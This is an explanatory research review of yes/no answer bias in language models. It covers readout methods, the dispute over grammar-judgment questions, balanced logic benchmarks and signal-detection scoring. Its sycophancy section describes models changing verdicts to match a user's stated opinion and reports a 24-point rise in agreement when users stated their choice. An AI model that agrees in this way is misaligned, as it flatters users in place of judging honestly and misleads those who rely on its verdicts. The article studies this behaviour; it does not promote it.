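# Affirmation bias in language models: answering Yes more often than No, and how this changes with possibility and necessity

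## Affirmation bias and the logic needed to test it

Affirmation bias is a tendency of language models to answer Yes to yes-or-no questions more often than Yes is the right answer. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and companies also use them to give short verdicts. Dentella and colleagues reported a "yes-response bias" in three models in 2023. Later work has found that some models lean towards No instead.

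Wang and Shi (2025), in *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*, tested ten language models on problems like the following. The premises are that either Jane is certainly watching a show or John is certainly reading a book, and that it is uncertain whether Jane is watching a show. The question is, "Can we infer that it's certain that John is reading a book?" The right answer is Yes, because the second premise rules out the alternative about Jane, leaving only the one about John. But a model could give that answer either by following the argument or out of a habit of answering Yes to everything.

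An answer bias is a preference for Yes or No beyond what the correct answers warrant. A bias towards Yes is an affirmation bias, and a bias towards No is a rejection bias, which *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) calls "negative bias". A model with a strong rejection bias would answer No to the question about John even though the argument holds. A model with a strong affirmation bias would answer that question correctly, but it would still answer Yes if an experimenter changed the premises so that the conclusion no longer followed.

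To detect affirmation bias, an experimenter has to compare the number of Yes answers a model gives with the number of questions whose correct answer is Yes. If the correct answer to eight out of ten questions is Yes, a model that answers Yes eight times may have made no mistakes. If the correct answer to only five is Yes, at least three of the model's eight Yes answers must be wrong. A model that always answers Yes would score 80% on the first set of questions and 50% on the second.

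Affirmation bias matters wherever someone acts on a one-word verdict. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that language models now screen content and grade the output of other models, and that evaluators read the single word as the model's judgment. If a website uses a model to screen new posts, the mistakes caused by a bias towards Yes depend on how the question is phrased. When the site asks whether a post is acceptable, the bias lets doubtful posts through, but when it asks whether a post breaks the rules, the same bias takes harmless posts down.

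### Low accuracy, acquiescence and sycophancy

A biased model and an inaccurate one can have similar scores. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on questions about words such as *must*, *probably* and *might*. The very small Qwen3 0.6B answered Yes nearly every time. On questions without negated wording, it was right in 99.7% of cases when the inference held and in 3% when it did not. Llama 3.1 8B had almost no bias toward either answer, but its accuracy was close to chance on every kind of question. Overall, Qwen3 scored 54.8% and Llama 46.3%, partly because Llama gave neither a Yes nor a No to about one prompt in seven, which Hasan and colleagues counted as errors.

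High accuracy does not rule out a bias either. Gemma 4 31B had the best overall score of the 29 models, at 81.8%. With valid and invalid inferences weighted equally, it was right about 87% of the time when the correct answer was No, but only about 67% when the correct answer was Yes.

Survey researchers have for decades studied a similar bias in people called acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a survey statement whatever it says. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, measured it by showing some respondents a claim, such as that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, and showing others its negation. Without acquiescence, the share of people who accept the claim should match the share who reject its negation. The gap was about 5 percentage points in a high-quality online panel and about 12 in a lower-quality one.

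An acquiescent person agrees with a claim, whereas a model that answers Yes may simply favour the word. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this by asking five models about passages from legal documents. Some prompts asked whether the model agreed with a classification of the passage, and others asked whether it disagreed, so that answering No meant agreeing. Compared with a neutral choice between two labels, all five models moved towards No in English when asked whether they agreed, and four of the five also did so when asked whether they disagreed. Those four therefore favoured the word No whether it meant agreeing or disagreeing.

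Sycophancy is another separate problem, because it requires a user with a view. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits Sharma and colleagues with a popular definition, in which a sycophantic model gives answers that match the user's beliefs rather than truthful ones. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) includes beliefs that the user only implies. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, 2026) note that researchers still disagree about how broadly to use the term. Some apply it to flattery and excessive validation, while the narrower sense concerns the verdict itself. In an example from Isley and colleagues, a user says that they like a poem and asks whether the model likes it too. If the model would otherwise have judged the poem bad but now calls it excellent, the user's opinion has changed the verdict.

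The question about John and his book contains no opinion, so a lean towards Yes on such questions is not a sign of sycophancy. Huang makes the same point about moral dilemmas in which the user takes no side.

When a user takes a side, an experiment has to separate a bias toward Yes from a tendency to agree with the user. Parikh (2026) did this for 106 models in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, using personal decisions such as naming a cat. Each model answered a neutral question ("Is Luna the better choice?") and a leading one ("Luna is the better choice, right?"), and Parikh asked about the rival name, Willow, in the same two ways. The score is the rate of agreement with the leading question minus the rate with the neutral one. A model that always answers Yes scores zero, and asking about both names cancels any preference for one of them. A preference for Yes that changed with the wording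 would not cancel. In a further test, the prompt stated the user's choice ("I've settled on Luna") before asking whether it was the better one. Agreement rose by 24 percentage points on average, which a fixed habit of answering Yes could not have produced.

### A probability for every possible next word

Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a probability to every word that could come next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives *all* a probability of 0.44, *the* 0.33, and other words less. The program picks one word, adds it to the text, and repeats. The model actually works with tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words.

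The probabilities start out as raw scores. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. In its simplest form, for the token Yes:

p(Yes) = exp(score of Yes) ÷ the sum of exp(score) over all tokens

Suppose a prompt ends with the question about John, followed by "Answer:", and that, for simplicity, the vocabulary has only three tokens. Yes has a score of 2, No has 1 and Maybe has 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this total gives Yes a probability of 0.67, No 0.24 and Maybe 0.09.

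A program that always takes the most probable token will write Yes. A program that samples, drawing a token at random according to the probabilities, will write No in about a quarter of its runs. In both cases, Yes and No have probabilities before the program writes anything, and these can change a lot without changing the written answer. If the score of No rose from 1 to 1.9, the probability of Yes would fall to 0.49 and that of No would rise to 0.44, but the first program would still write Yes.

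### What follows, what is possible and what is certain

Testing whether a model answers Yes more often than it should requires questions with definite right answers, and logic is a convenient source of them. An inference is valid if its conclusion is true in every case where its premises are true. For example, "If it is Sunday, the museum is closed" and "It is Sunday" together imply "The museum is closed." A fallacy is an inference whose conclusion can be false while its premises are true. It would be a fallacy to infer "It is Sunday" from "If it is Sunday, the museum is closed" and "The museum is closed," because the museum might be closed for repairs on a Thursday.

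Wang and Shi turn arguments of both kinds into questions about whether we can infer the conclusion. The right answer is Yes for a valid inference and No for a fallacy, regardless of what the sentences are about or whether the premises are true. For example, the first museum argument remains valid on a Tuesday, when one of its premises is false.

A No to such a question means that the conclusion does not follow, but the conclusion may still be true. Suppose a museum is closed on a Sunday, and was also closed for repairs one Thursday. The correct answer to "Is it Sunday?" is Yes, but the correct answer to "Can we infer from the closed door that it is Sunday?" is No, because the door was also closed on that Thursday. Someone who mistook the second question for the first would wrongly answer Yes because they misread the question, not because they preferred the word Yes.

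Claims also differ in modality, which is whether they present something as plain fact, as possible, or as necessary or certain. Logicians write ◇p for "it is possible that p" and □p for "it is necessary that p". They usually explain these symbols using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. In Wang and Shi's example, "Alice may be eating" is true if Alice is eating in at least one possible world, and "Alice must be eating" is true if she is eating in all of them.

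Which worlds count depends on the subject. Wang and Shi intend their sentences to concern what could be the case at all, which logicians call the alethic reading. Hasan and colleagues study the epistemic reading, which concerns what someone knows or believes, so that the relevant worlds are the ones that this person's information leaves open. Most everyday uses of *might* and *must* about facts are of this second sort. Suppose a customer knows only that a parcel will arrive on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday. That leaves three kinds of world:

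| Claim | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is possible that the parcel arrives on Monday (◇) | true | false | false | True: one world is enough |
| It is certain that the parcel arrives on Monday (□) | true | false | false | False: two worlds go against it |
| It is certain that the parcel arrives by Wednesday (□) | true | true | true | True: it holds in every world |

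Possibility and necessity can each be defined using the other. ◇p is equivalent to ¬□¬p, where ¬ means "not", so something is possible exactly when it is not certain to be false. For example, "The parcel may arrive on Monday" means "It is not certain that the parcel won't arrive on Monday". This is because □¬p means that p is false in every world, so its negation means that p is true in at least one world, which is the meaning of ◇p.

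The position of "not" can change whether a sentence is true. In the example, "It is not certain that the parcel will arrive on Monday" (¬□p) is true, but "It is certain that the parcel will not arrive on Monday" (□¬p) is false, because the parcel could still arrive on Monday.

Hasan and colleagues treat a claim as probable when its probability is at least one half, so "probable" is weaker than "certain" and stronger than "possible". Inferring a weaker claim from a stronger one is valid, but the reverse is a fallacy. Suppose the parcel has a 10% chance of arriving on Monday, 60% on Tuesday and 30% on Wednesday. It is certain to arrive by Wednesday, so it probably will, and so it might. However, a Monday arrival is possible but not probable, and a Tuesday arrival is probable but not certain.

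A plain statement such as "the parcel arrives on Tuesday" is weaker than the claim that this is certain and stronger than the claim that it is possible, provided that the actual world is among the possible worlds being considered. It is neither stronger nor weaker than the claim that this is probable, because unlikely things sometimes happen and likely ones sometimes don't.

Because of this ordering, the same information supports fewer conclusions as certainties than as possibilities, so No will often be the right answer to more questions about certainty. A model that answers No to more of them may be correct rather than biased. Wang and Shi avoid this problem by using the same modality in the premises and the conclusion. In the question about John, let A stand for "it's certain that Jane is watching a show" and B for "it's certain that John is reading a book". The argument is then "A or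 B; not A; so B", which is just as valid when A and B are plain statements or statements about what is possible. Wang and Shi pair four valid forms with four fallacies at each modality, so exactly half of the right answers are Yes in all three cases. They found that models leaned towards Yes on plain claims and towards No on claims of certainty, and a different mix of right answers cannot explain this change.

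## Reading the answer: the written word or the relative probability of Yes

There are two ways to find out how a model answers a yes-or-no question. A tester can let the model write its reply and record the word, or can stop just before the reply begins and read the probabilities of Yes and No as the next token. Testers who read the probabilities usually combine them into the relative probability of Yes:

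relative probability of Yes = P(Yes) ÷ (P(Yes) + P(No))

If P(Yes) is 0.30 and P(No) is 0.20, the relative probability of Yes is 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.60. The formula leaves out the remaining 0.50, which is the probability of other tokens, such as the first word of a longer reply.

The written word doesn't show how close the probabilities of Yes and No were. In the earlier three-token example, raising the score of No lowered the relative probability of Yes from 0.73 to 0.52, but greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, still produced Yes.

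The same bias can therefore look large or small, depending on the measure. Suppose a tester asks 100 questions, half of which have Yes as the right answer, and the relative probability of Yes is 0.55 every time. With greedy decoding the model writes Yes 100 times, the largest possible bias toward Yes. But its average relative probability of Yes is only 5 percentage points above 50%, the share of questions whose right answer is Yes. The first measure describes what a user would see, and the second shows that a small change in the prompt might reverse those answers.

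Wang and Shi scored their ten models by soft accuracy, which is the average relative probability of the right answer. A model that gives Yes a relative probability of 0.60 scores 0.60 when the right answer is Yes and 0.40 when it is No. If it were scored by its written answers instead, it would get 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

### Spelling variants and missing probability

A model's vocabulary usually contains several tokens for the same word, such as "Yes", "yes" and copies of each that begin with a space. Reading the wrong ones can make a model appear to have a bias it lacks. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, asked LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures, whether various objects were present. Half of the right answers were Yes. In all 9,000 answers, the model wrote the capitalised word with a leading space. A program that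 compared the lower-case forms without a space, which the model never wrote, counted 76.0% of the answers to the hardest 3,000 questions as Yes. The model had written Yes to only 45.2% of them, so the program made a slight lean towards No look like a strong affirmation bias. Jayakumar and Thilak also checked six papers that report improvements on these questions, and none states how it read the answers.

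The list of variants has to come from each model's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. When Jayakumar and Thilak reused LLaVA-1.5's token numbers on a related model with a different vocabulary, the two-token list gave exactly the same score as always answering Yes, and an eight-token list produced no correct Yes answers.

Testers treat the variants of each word differently. Jayakumar and Thilak use only the most probable variant, because a greedy program writes only the most probable token. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) adds the probabilities of all the variants. The choice can reverse the answer. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.25, "yes" 0.20 and "No" 0.30, the first method gives Yes a relative probability of 0.25 ÷ 0.55 = 0.45, and the second gives 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 0.60. The first method predicts what a greedy program would write, and the second predicts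 how often a sampling program would write some form of Yes rather than No.

These details matter most when Yes and No are almost equally probable. *RAMP* (Zeng, Oiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a picture question on which the lower-case tokens gave Yes a relative probability of 0.44. Using the most probable spelling of each word raised it to 0.54, which changed the answer to Yes, the correct answer and the word the model wrote. Over 500 questions, the same change raised the accuracy of that model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, from 85.2% to 86.6%, but lowered that of TinyLLaVA-1.1B from 82.4% to 78.4%.

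Another problem is that the formula ignores any probability outside Yes and No. A model that gives Yes 0.003 and No 0.002 also has a relative probability of 0.60, although it would almost never write either word. Careful testers therefore report how much of the total probability their answer words cover. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), where models labelled patients HIGH or LOW risk, variants of those two words covered at least 98% of the probability in every run. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) flags cases where the valid answers cover less than 90% and excludes them from any analysis that needs the full distribution.

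Some of the probability that goes to neither Yes nor No may belong to refusals. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) discards tokens such as "As", which can open a reply like "As an AI model I cannot...". The calculation then gives a preference between Yes and No even when the model would probably have declined to answer.

Written answers also need scoring rules. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) asked for one-word answers, accepted typos and "yep", and scored "maybe" and "unclear" as wrong. This works for measuring accuracy, but it can mislead a test for bias. A model that replied "maybe" whenever the right answer was No would score the same on those questions as a model that always said Yes. Counting such replies separately can avoid the confusion.

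Longer replies are harder to score. Jayakumar and Thilak had a program search the text of another model, InstructBLIP, for the first "yes" or "no". The text did not start with the answer, so the program picked up the word from the wrong place and scored the model as if it had said Yes to everything. The model's token probabilities did not show this problem. A tester can also have a second model convert long replies into Yes or No.

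### The dispute over grammar questions

The choice of readout, meaning how a tester reads the answer, became controversial after *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023) reported a yes-response bias. The researchers asked ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-3 (davinci2 and davinci3), "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" and recorded the written answers. Each model judged 80 sentences, half of them grammatical, ten times each, for 2,400 answers in total.

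The models answered Yes 74.7% of the time, although Yes was right only half the time. The rate was 60.0% for davinci2, 75% for ChatGPT and 89.1% for davinci3. Accuracy was between 55% and 59% for all three. These figures imply that davinci3 was right about 95% of the time on grammatical sentences and about one time in six on ungrammatical ones. Eighty human participants judged the same sentences and were well above chance on both kinds.

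Even within this experiment, the size of the bias depended on how the researchers counted. When they replaced each set of ten answers with the more frequent one, so that seven Yeses and three Nos counted as a single Yes, the share of Yes rose from 74.7% to 85.0%.

Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models were insensitive to violations of grammar. Hu and Levy had already questioned this kind of inference earlier in 2023. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, they argued that a question about grammar tests both whether a model knows the grammar and whether it can report on it. They compared such questions with a more direct method, which measures the probability a model gives to the words of a whole sentence. A model passes the direct test if it gives "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied".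 Across six models, the direct method nearly always did best.

Wang and Shi cite this work as their reason for using relative probabilities instead of written answers, but it supports that choice less than it seems to. For single sentences, Hu and Levy's prompts asked for Yes or No, and they scored the result by comparing P(Yes) with P(No), not by collecting written words. Their experiment therefore shows that sentence probabilities have an advantage over questions, but it doesn't compare relative probabilities with written answers. A better reason to use relative probabilities is that they preserve differences that a written Yes hides.

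Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, used those differences to identify the grammatical sentence in a pair. They asked about each sentence separately and chose the one with the higher relative probability of Yes. If the value is 0.95 for the grammatical sentence and 0.80 for the other, the model would write Yes both times but still rank the two correctly. On English pairs, this was the most accurate method for five of six models. Llama-3-70B-Instruct chose correctly 88.9% of the time, compared with 77.1% when the researchers used sentence probabilities.

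Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied to Dentella and colleagues with two new tests. For the first, they wrote a counterpart to each of the 80 sentences, changing only the grammatical feature being tested. The models nearly always gave the grammatical version a higher probability. The exception was sentences with one clause nested inside another, on which the human participants had also done badly, with 47.1% accuracy. This suggests that the models had learned much of the grammar. The test could not show whether they had a bias towards Yes, because it did not include yes-or-no questions.

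The second test does bear on the bias. Hu and colleagues gave models the same instructions as the human participants, who had been told to press C if a sentence was correct and N if it was not. The bias disappeared in davinci3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, but not in davinci2. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were also more accurate than the people. Davinci3 still performed near chance, so favouring Yes does not fully explain its poor accuracy.

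The new prompt replaced the answer words with letters and told the models to choose between two options, whereas the original question had left the form of the reply open. Either change could have removed the bias. Hu and colleagues also questioned some of the labels used to score the answers. Dentella and colleagues had labelled sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work" ungrammatical, but 43% of participants accepted them. If such sentences are acceptable, some of the Yes answers that counted towards the bias were not errors.

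The original researchers objected in *Reply to Hu et al* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024) that people can judge a sentence without seeing a counterpart, so models should have to do the same. They argued that if sentence probability reflects grammaticality, some cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off they found sorted only 60% of sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3. They also criticised the scoring of the second test, in which the reply "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" had counted as the answer C. They did not report a new count of how often the models judged sentences correct, so the reply does not show how much the scoring affected the bias.

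Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, argue that no probability cut-off should cleanly separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, because a sentence's probability also depends on how likely anyone is to express its message. For example, a model may give the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself" a higher probability than the grammatical "Cordelia went to the store herself", because Cordelia is a rare name. Pairing sentences with similar meanings largely removes this problem. In their data, models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of pairs, even though the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlapped heavily without pairing.

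In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection, that a low probability does not necessarily mean a sentence is ungrammatical. In eight models, sentences with odd meanings, such as one about craving a glass of "cold laptops", had even lower probabilities than sentences with the words in the wrong order.

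The original researchers, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2024), also tested newer models with their own question in *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, collecting 400 judgments each from Bard, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4. ChatGPT-4 was right 80% of the time, compared with 76% for people. The researchers report that it had no yes-response bias because it was the only one of the three models to score above chance on ungrammatical sentences. But it was right on 93.5% of grammatical sentences, so its overall accuracy implies only about 66% on ungrammatical ones. It must have said Yes more than 60% of the time when half of the right answers were Yes. By the definition used here, that is still an affirmation bias, though a much weaker one than davinci3 had.

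### Hidden probabilities and models that reason first

Many companies do not let outsiders read their models' probabilities. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI withdrew access to arbitrary token probabilities for one of its models two days before a conference accepted their paper. Wang and Shi could not get probabilities from OpenAI's o1 or Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, so they scored those two models by their written answers to 2,000 questions. They warn that these results are not directly comparable with the soft accuracies of the other ten models.

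Some services reveal only the few most probable tokens. The models in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* returned the top five. If Yes is among the five and No is not, a tester knows only that No is at most as probable as the fifth token.

A tester without access to probabilities can ask the same question many times and count the answers. According to *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025), when the prompt contains no worked examples, the stability of repeated answers depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the program chooses tokens. At a temperature of zero, the program takes the most probable token, so repeating the question adds almost no information. At higher temperatures, the count is informative but requires many runs. If a model has a 60% chance of saying Yes, the share of Yes will typically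 be off by about 15 percentage points in 10 answers and about 5 in 100.

Relative probabilities also work poorly for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because the first token of the reply is the start of the reasoning. A tester could read the probabilities of Yes and No after the reasoning ends, but by then the reasoning has usually settled the answer. If its last sentence is "So the conclusion follows," the probability of Yes will be close to 1, even if another run of the same model would have reached No.

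A model's opening token may reveal little about its answer. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the chat version of Gemma 4 31B gave its most probable opening token a probability of 0.995 on maths problems. It solved about as many problems when forced to start with less probable tokens, so the high probability reflected near-certainty about how to begin rather than about the solution.

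The first token can mislead even when a model gives no reasoning, because the model may begin with something other than its answer. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token probabilities with the answers that chat models wrote to multiple-choice questions. The two often disagreed, especially on sensitive topics where the models were likely to refuse. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that the written answers were more robust to changes in the questions than the first-token answers were. Where the two agreed, they were about equally robust.

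### Yes or No compared with a rating

Both readouts force a model to choose between two answers, which can change the result. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, to answer as survey respondents with particular backgrounds would. The first experiment used 210 statements about values, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." The models rated their support from 0 to 10 in one version and answered Yes or No in another. Lu and colleagues counted ratings above the midpoint as support.

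Support fell from 74.5% with ratings to 60.7% with Yes or No. A preference for the word No could have caused this, so Lu and colleagues also tried digits. Support was 65.7% when 1 meant support and 0 meant opposition, and 58.7% when they swapped the digits. So the models were more negative with only two options, even without the words Yes and No. People may behave differently. Lu and colleagues cite a study of Honduran households in which respondents were 13% more likely to say Yes when the choice was binary than on a continuous scale.

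Statements about values have no agreed right answers, so the first experiment cannot show which format was closer to the truth. The second experiment used 213 news headlines that people had rated from negative to positive. The models called 39.9% of the headlines positive when they rated them on a six-point scale, but only 24.6% when they chose between the letters K and L, which alternated as the label for "positive". Compared with the human ratings, the models' ratings had no consistent bias, but their two-way choices were too negative.

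Lu and colleagues then returned to Yes and No answers. When asked "is this headline positive?", the models answered Yes for 23.2% of the headlines, classing about 77% as negative. When asked "is this headline negative?", they answered No for 59.3%, classing only about 41% as negative. A bias toward the word No would produce a gap in this direction. It would also lead a tester who asked only the first question to overestimate how negative the models' judgments were.

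A rating cannot replace the relative probability of Yes, although both can be written as a number between 0 and 1. A model might rate a statement 6 out of 10 every time, indicating moderate support, and also answer Yes every time. Its rating would be 0.6, but its relative probability of Yes would be close to 1.

### Which readout suits which purpose

Someone who wants to know how a working system will behave should record its written answers, using the system's own prompt and sampling settings. If a website uses greedy decoding and removes a post whenever the model answers Yes, it will remove the post whether the relative probability of Yes was 0.52 or 0.98.

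Relative probabilities are better for detecting small effects when the model answers immediately and the tester can see its probabilities. If a claim of certainty lowers the relative probability of Yes from 0.90 to 0.60, a model that always writes the more probable answer will still write Yes, and a tester who looks only at the words will miss the change. To rule out the errors described above, the tester should also report the total probability of the answer words and check some of the results against written replies.

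For models that reason before answering or whose probabilities are unavailable, the practical choice is to sample many complete replies and count the final answers. These counts include the effects of the reasoning, so they are not directly comparable with relative probabilities from models that answer immediately.

To test whether a model can distinguish valid arguments from fallacies at all, one can adapt the method of Ide and colleagues and check whether the relative probability of Yes is higher for the valid argument in each matched pair. A constant bias towards Yes raises both values without changing their order, so it doesn't affect this comparison, and the comparison can't measure it.

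## Balancing the questions and scoring the bias

Hasan and colleagues designed their benchmark of probability words so that Yes and No are right equally often. It has 14,320 prompts, and the published tables for its 29 models are detailed enough to check the scoring.

### Four kinds of question

Each prompt gives one or more premises and asks about a conclusion. The inference is either valid or a fallacy. The question's polarity is either affirmative, asking whether the conclusion holds, or negated, asking whether it fails to hold. Combining validity with polarity gives four cells.

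The examples below all concern the conclusion "it is probable that Savir will be at the party". The last column gives the accuracy of Qwen3 0.6B, the very small model that answered Yes nearly every time, on all the questions in each cell.

| Premise | Question | Right answer | Accuracy of Qwen3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savir must be at the party (valid) | Is it true that...? | Yes | 0.997 |
| Savir must be at the party (valid) | Is it false that...? | No | 0.160 |
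| Savir might be at the party (fallacy) | Is it true that...? | No | 0.030 |
| Savir might be at the party (fallacy) | Is it false that...? | Yes | 0.878 |

Of the benchmark's 15 templates, 11 are valid inferences and four are fallacies, so with affirmative questions alone a model could score 73% by always answering Yes. Negating a question reverses its right answer, so pairing every affirmative question with a negated one makes Yes right exactly half the time.

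Hasan and colleagues asked the questions in five forms. Four begin with "Is it true that", "Is it correct that", "Is it valid to conclude that" or "Does it follow that". The fifth has no introductory phrase, as in "Is it probable that Savir will be at the party?" They also varied the names and activities to check whether models respond to the logic or to incidental details. The activity made little difference, with an average gap of 3.4 percentage points between a model's best and worst activity.

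The models answered without reasoning first wherever their settings allowed it, and a program read only the first word of each answer. The results therefore describe immediate answers, and a model that reasons before answering might do better.

### The bias score and the competence floor

Acc(Yes) is a model's accuracy on questions whose right answer is Yes, and Acc(No) is its accuracy on those whose right answer is No. Each is the average of two cells, with equal weight, so the more numerous valid inferences do not dominate. Hasan and colleagues calculate two scores from them:

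Bias = Acc(Yes) − Acc(No)

Competence floor = the lower of Acc(Yes) and Acc(No)

For Qwen3 0.6B, the calculation is:

Acc(Yes) = (0.997 + 0.878) ÷ 2 = 0.9375

Acc(No) = (0.160 + 0.030) ÷ 2 = 0.095

Bias = 0.9375 − 0.095 = +0.84

Competence floor = 0.095

A model that always answers Yes has a bias of +1, and one that always answers No has a bias of −1. Both have a floor of 0. Random guessing gives a bias of 0 and a floor of 0.5, and perfect answers give a bias of 0 and a floor of 1.

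Using both polarities also separates a preference for a word from a tendency to accept conclusions. A model that accepts too many conclusions but has no preference for either word will wrongly answer Yes when asked whether a fallacy's conclusion is true, and No when asked whether it is false. If the test used only affirmative questions, this would look like a bias towards Yes. With all four cells, the two kinds of mistake lower Acc(No) and Acc(Yes) equally, and the bias score stays at zero.

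Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, reversed their questions for the same reason. They described situations such as a very dry room and asked whether using a particular tool, such as a humidifier, would be wise. Most models answered Yes less often than they should have. The researchers then asked 16 models whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that No meant approval. For four of them, the low approval rate came mostly from a bias toward the word No. The other twelve still approved of tools too rarely after the researchers corrected for that bias.

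The competence floor is useful because a model cannot raise it by always giving the same answer. But it is not independent of the bias score, since the lower of two numbers equals their average minus half the gap between them:

Competence floor = average of Acc(Yes) and Acc(No) − half the size of the bias

For Qwen3 0.6B, this is 0.516 − 0.421 = 0.095. Hasan and colleagues report that models with larger biases had lower floors, with a correlation of −0.82. The formula produces part of that relationship automatically, so the correlation is weak evidence that biased models reason worse.

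Other summary scores can also miss a bias. *ChaosBench-Logic v2* (Thomas, 2026) asked models true-or-false questions about dynamical systems, which change over time according to fixed rules. Llama 3.1 8B was right on 32% of the questions whose answer was True and 88% of those whose answer was False. Its overall accuracy was 60.2%, compared with 50.5% for always answering False. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the rates for True and False questions, was also 0.60, so neither score showed the gap between those rates.

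Thomas prefers the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random answers and 1 for perfect ones. Llama scored 0.24, so its answers were only weakly related to the truth. Its accuracy on true items minus its accuracy on false items was 0.32 − 0.88 = −0.56, which shows a strong lean towards False that the coefficient alone does not show. On the benchmark by Hasan and colleagues, the same model had a bias of only +0.03, so a bias measured with one set of questions and answer words may be absent with another.

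### Sensitivity and criterion

A low floor can come from poor reasoning, a strong bias or both. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, measures the two separately. Sensitivity (d′) is how well someone distinguishes two kinds of case, and the criterion (c) is how much evidence they need before they answer Yes.

Dong and colleagues give an example of two models with similar accuracy but opposite biases. On a test of when to call a software tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, so they were about equally sensitive to whether the tool was needed. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most questions, including many where it should not have.

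To calculate the two numbers for a yes-or-no test, let H be the share of Yes answers when Yes is right, and FA the share of Yes answers when No is right. These are the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(FA))

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. If a model answers Yes equally often whether or not Yes is right, its sensitivity is zero. The criterion is negative if the model leans towards Yes and positive if it leans towards No.

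Qwen3 0.6B had a hit rate of 0.9375 and an accuracy of 0.095 on questions whose correct answer was No. It always answered Yes or No, so its false-alarm rate was 1 − 0.095 = 0.905. The z-scores for the hit and false-alarm rates are 1.53 and 1.31, which give a sensitivity of about 0.2 and a criterion of about −1.4. The model barely distinguished the two kinds of question and was strongly biased towards Yes.

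The same arithmetic on the published tables gives these values for three other models:

| Model | Acc(Yes) | Acc(No) | Floor | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.2 | −1.4 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.287 | 0.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.518 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.675 | 1.6 | +0.3 |

Gemma 3 12B has a floor above 0.5 even though its sensitivity is close to zero. Granite 3.2 8B is more sensitive, but it leans towards No, which puts its floor far below 0.5. So "competence floor" is a slightly misleading name, because a biased model can score lower than a less able model that is unbiased.

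The sensitivities are approximate because the formulas assume that the evidence varies equally in both kinds of case. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found this assumption false in all 42 conditions of a test with three small models answering factual questions. When it is false, a change in the criterion can alter the calculated sensitivity, so comparisons between models with very different criteria, such as Granite and Gemma 3 12B, are the least reliable. However, Granite also has the higher accuracy when all four cells count equally (58.7% against 52.6%), and that comparison does not depend on the assumption.

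### Which answer the 29 models favoured

Only nine of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5. Their floors ranged from 0.518 (Gemma 3 12B) to 0.675 (Gemma 4 31B). The nine included Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.642) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.570). Eleven models had floors below 0.30.

A count from the published table shows 15 models leaning towards Yes and 14 towards No. Qwen3 0.6B (+0.84) and DeepSeek-R1 14B (+0.82) had the largest biases towards Yes, and Gemma 4 E2B (−0.66) and Granite 3.2 8B (−0.60) had the largest towards No. Among the nine models with floors above 0.5, only Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 3 27B leaned towards Yes, neither by more than 0.10.

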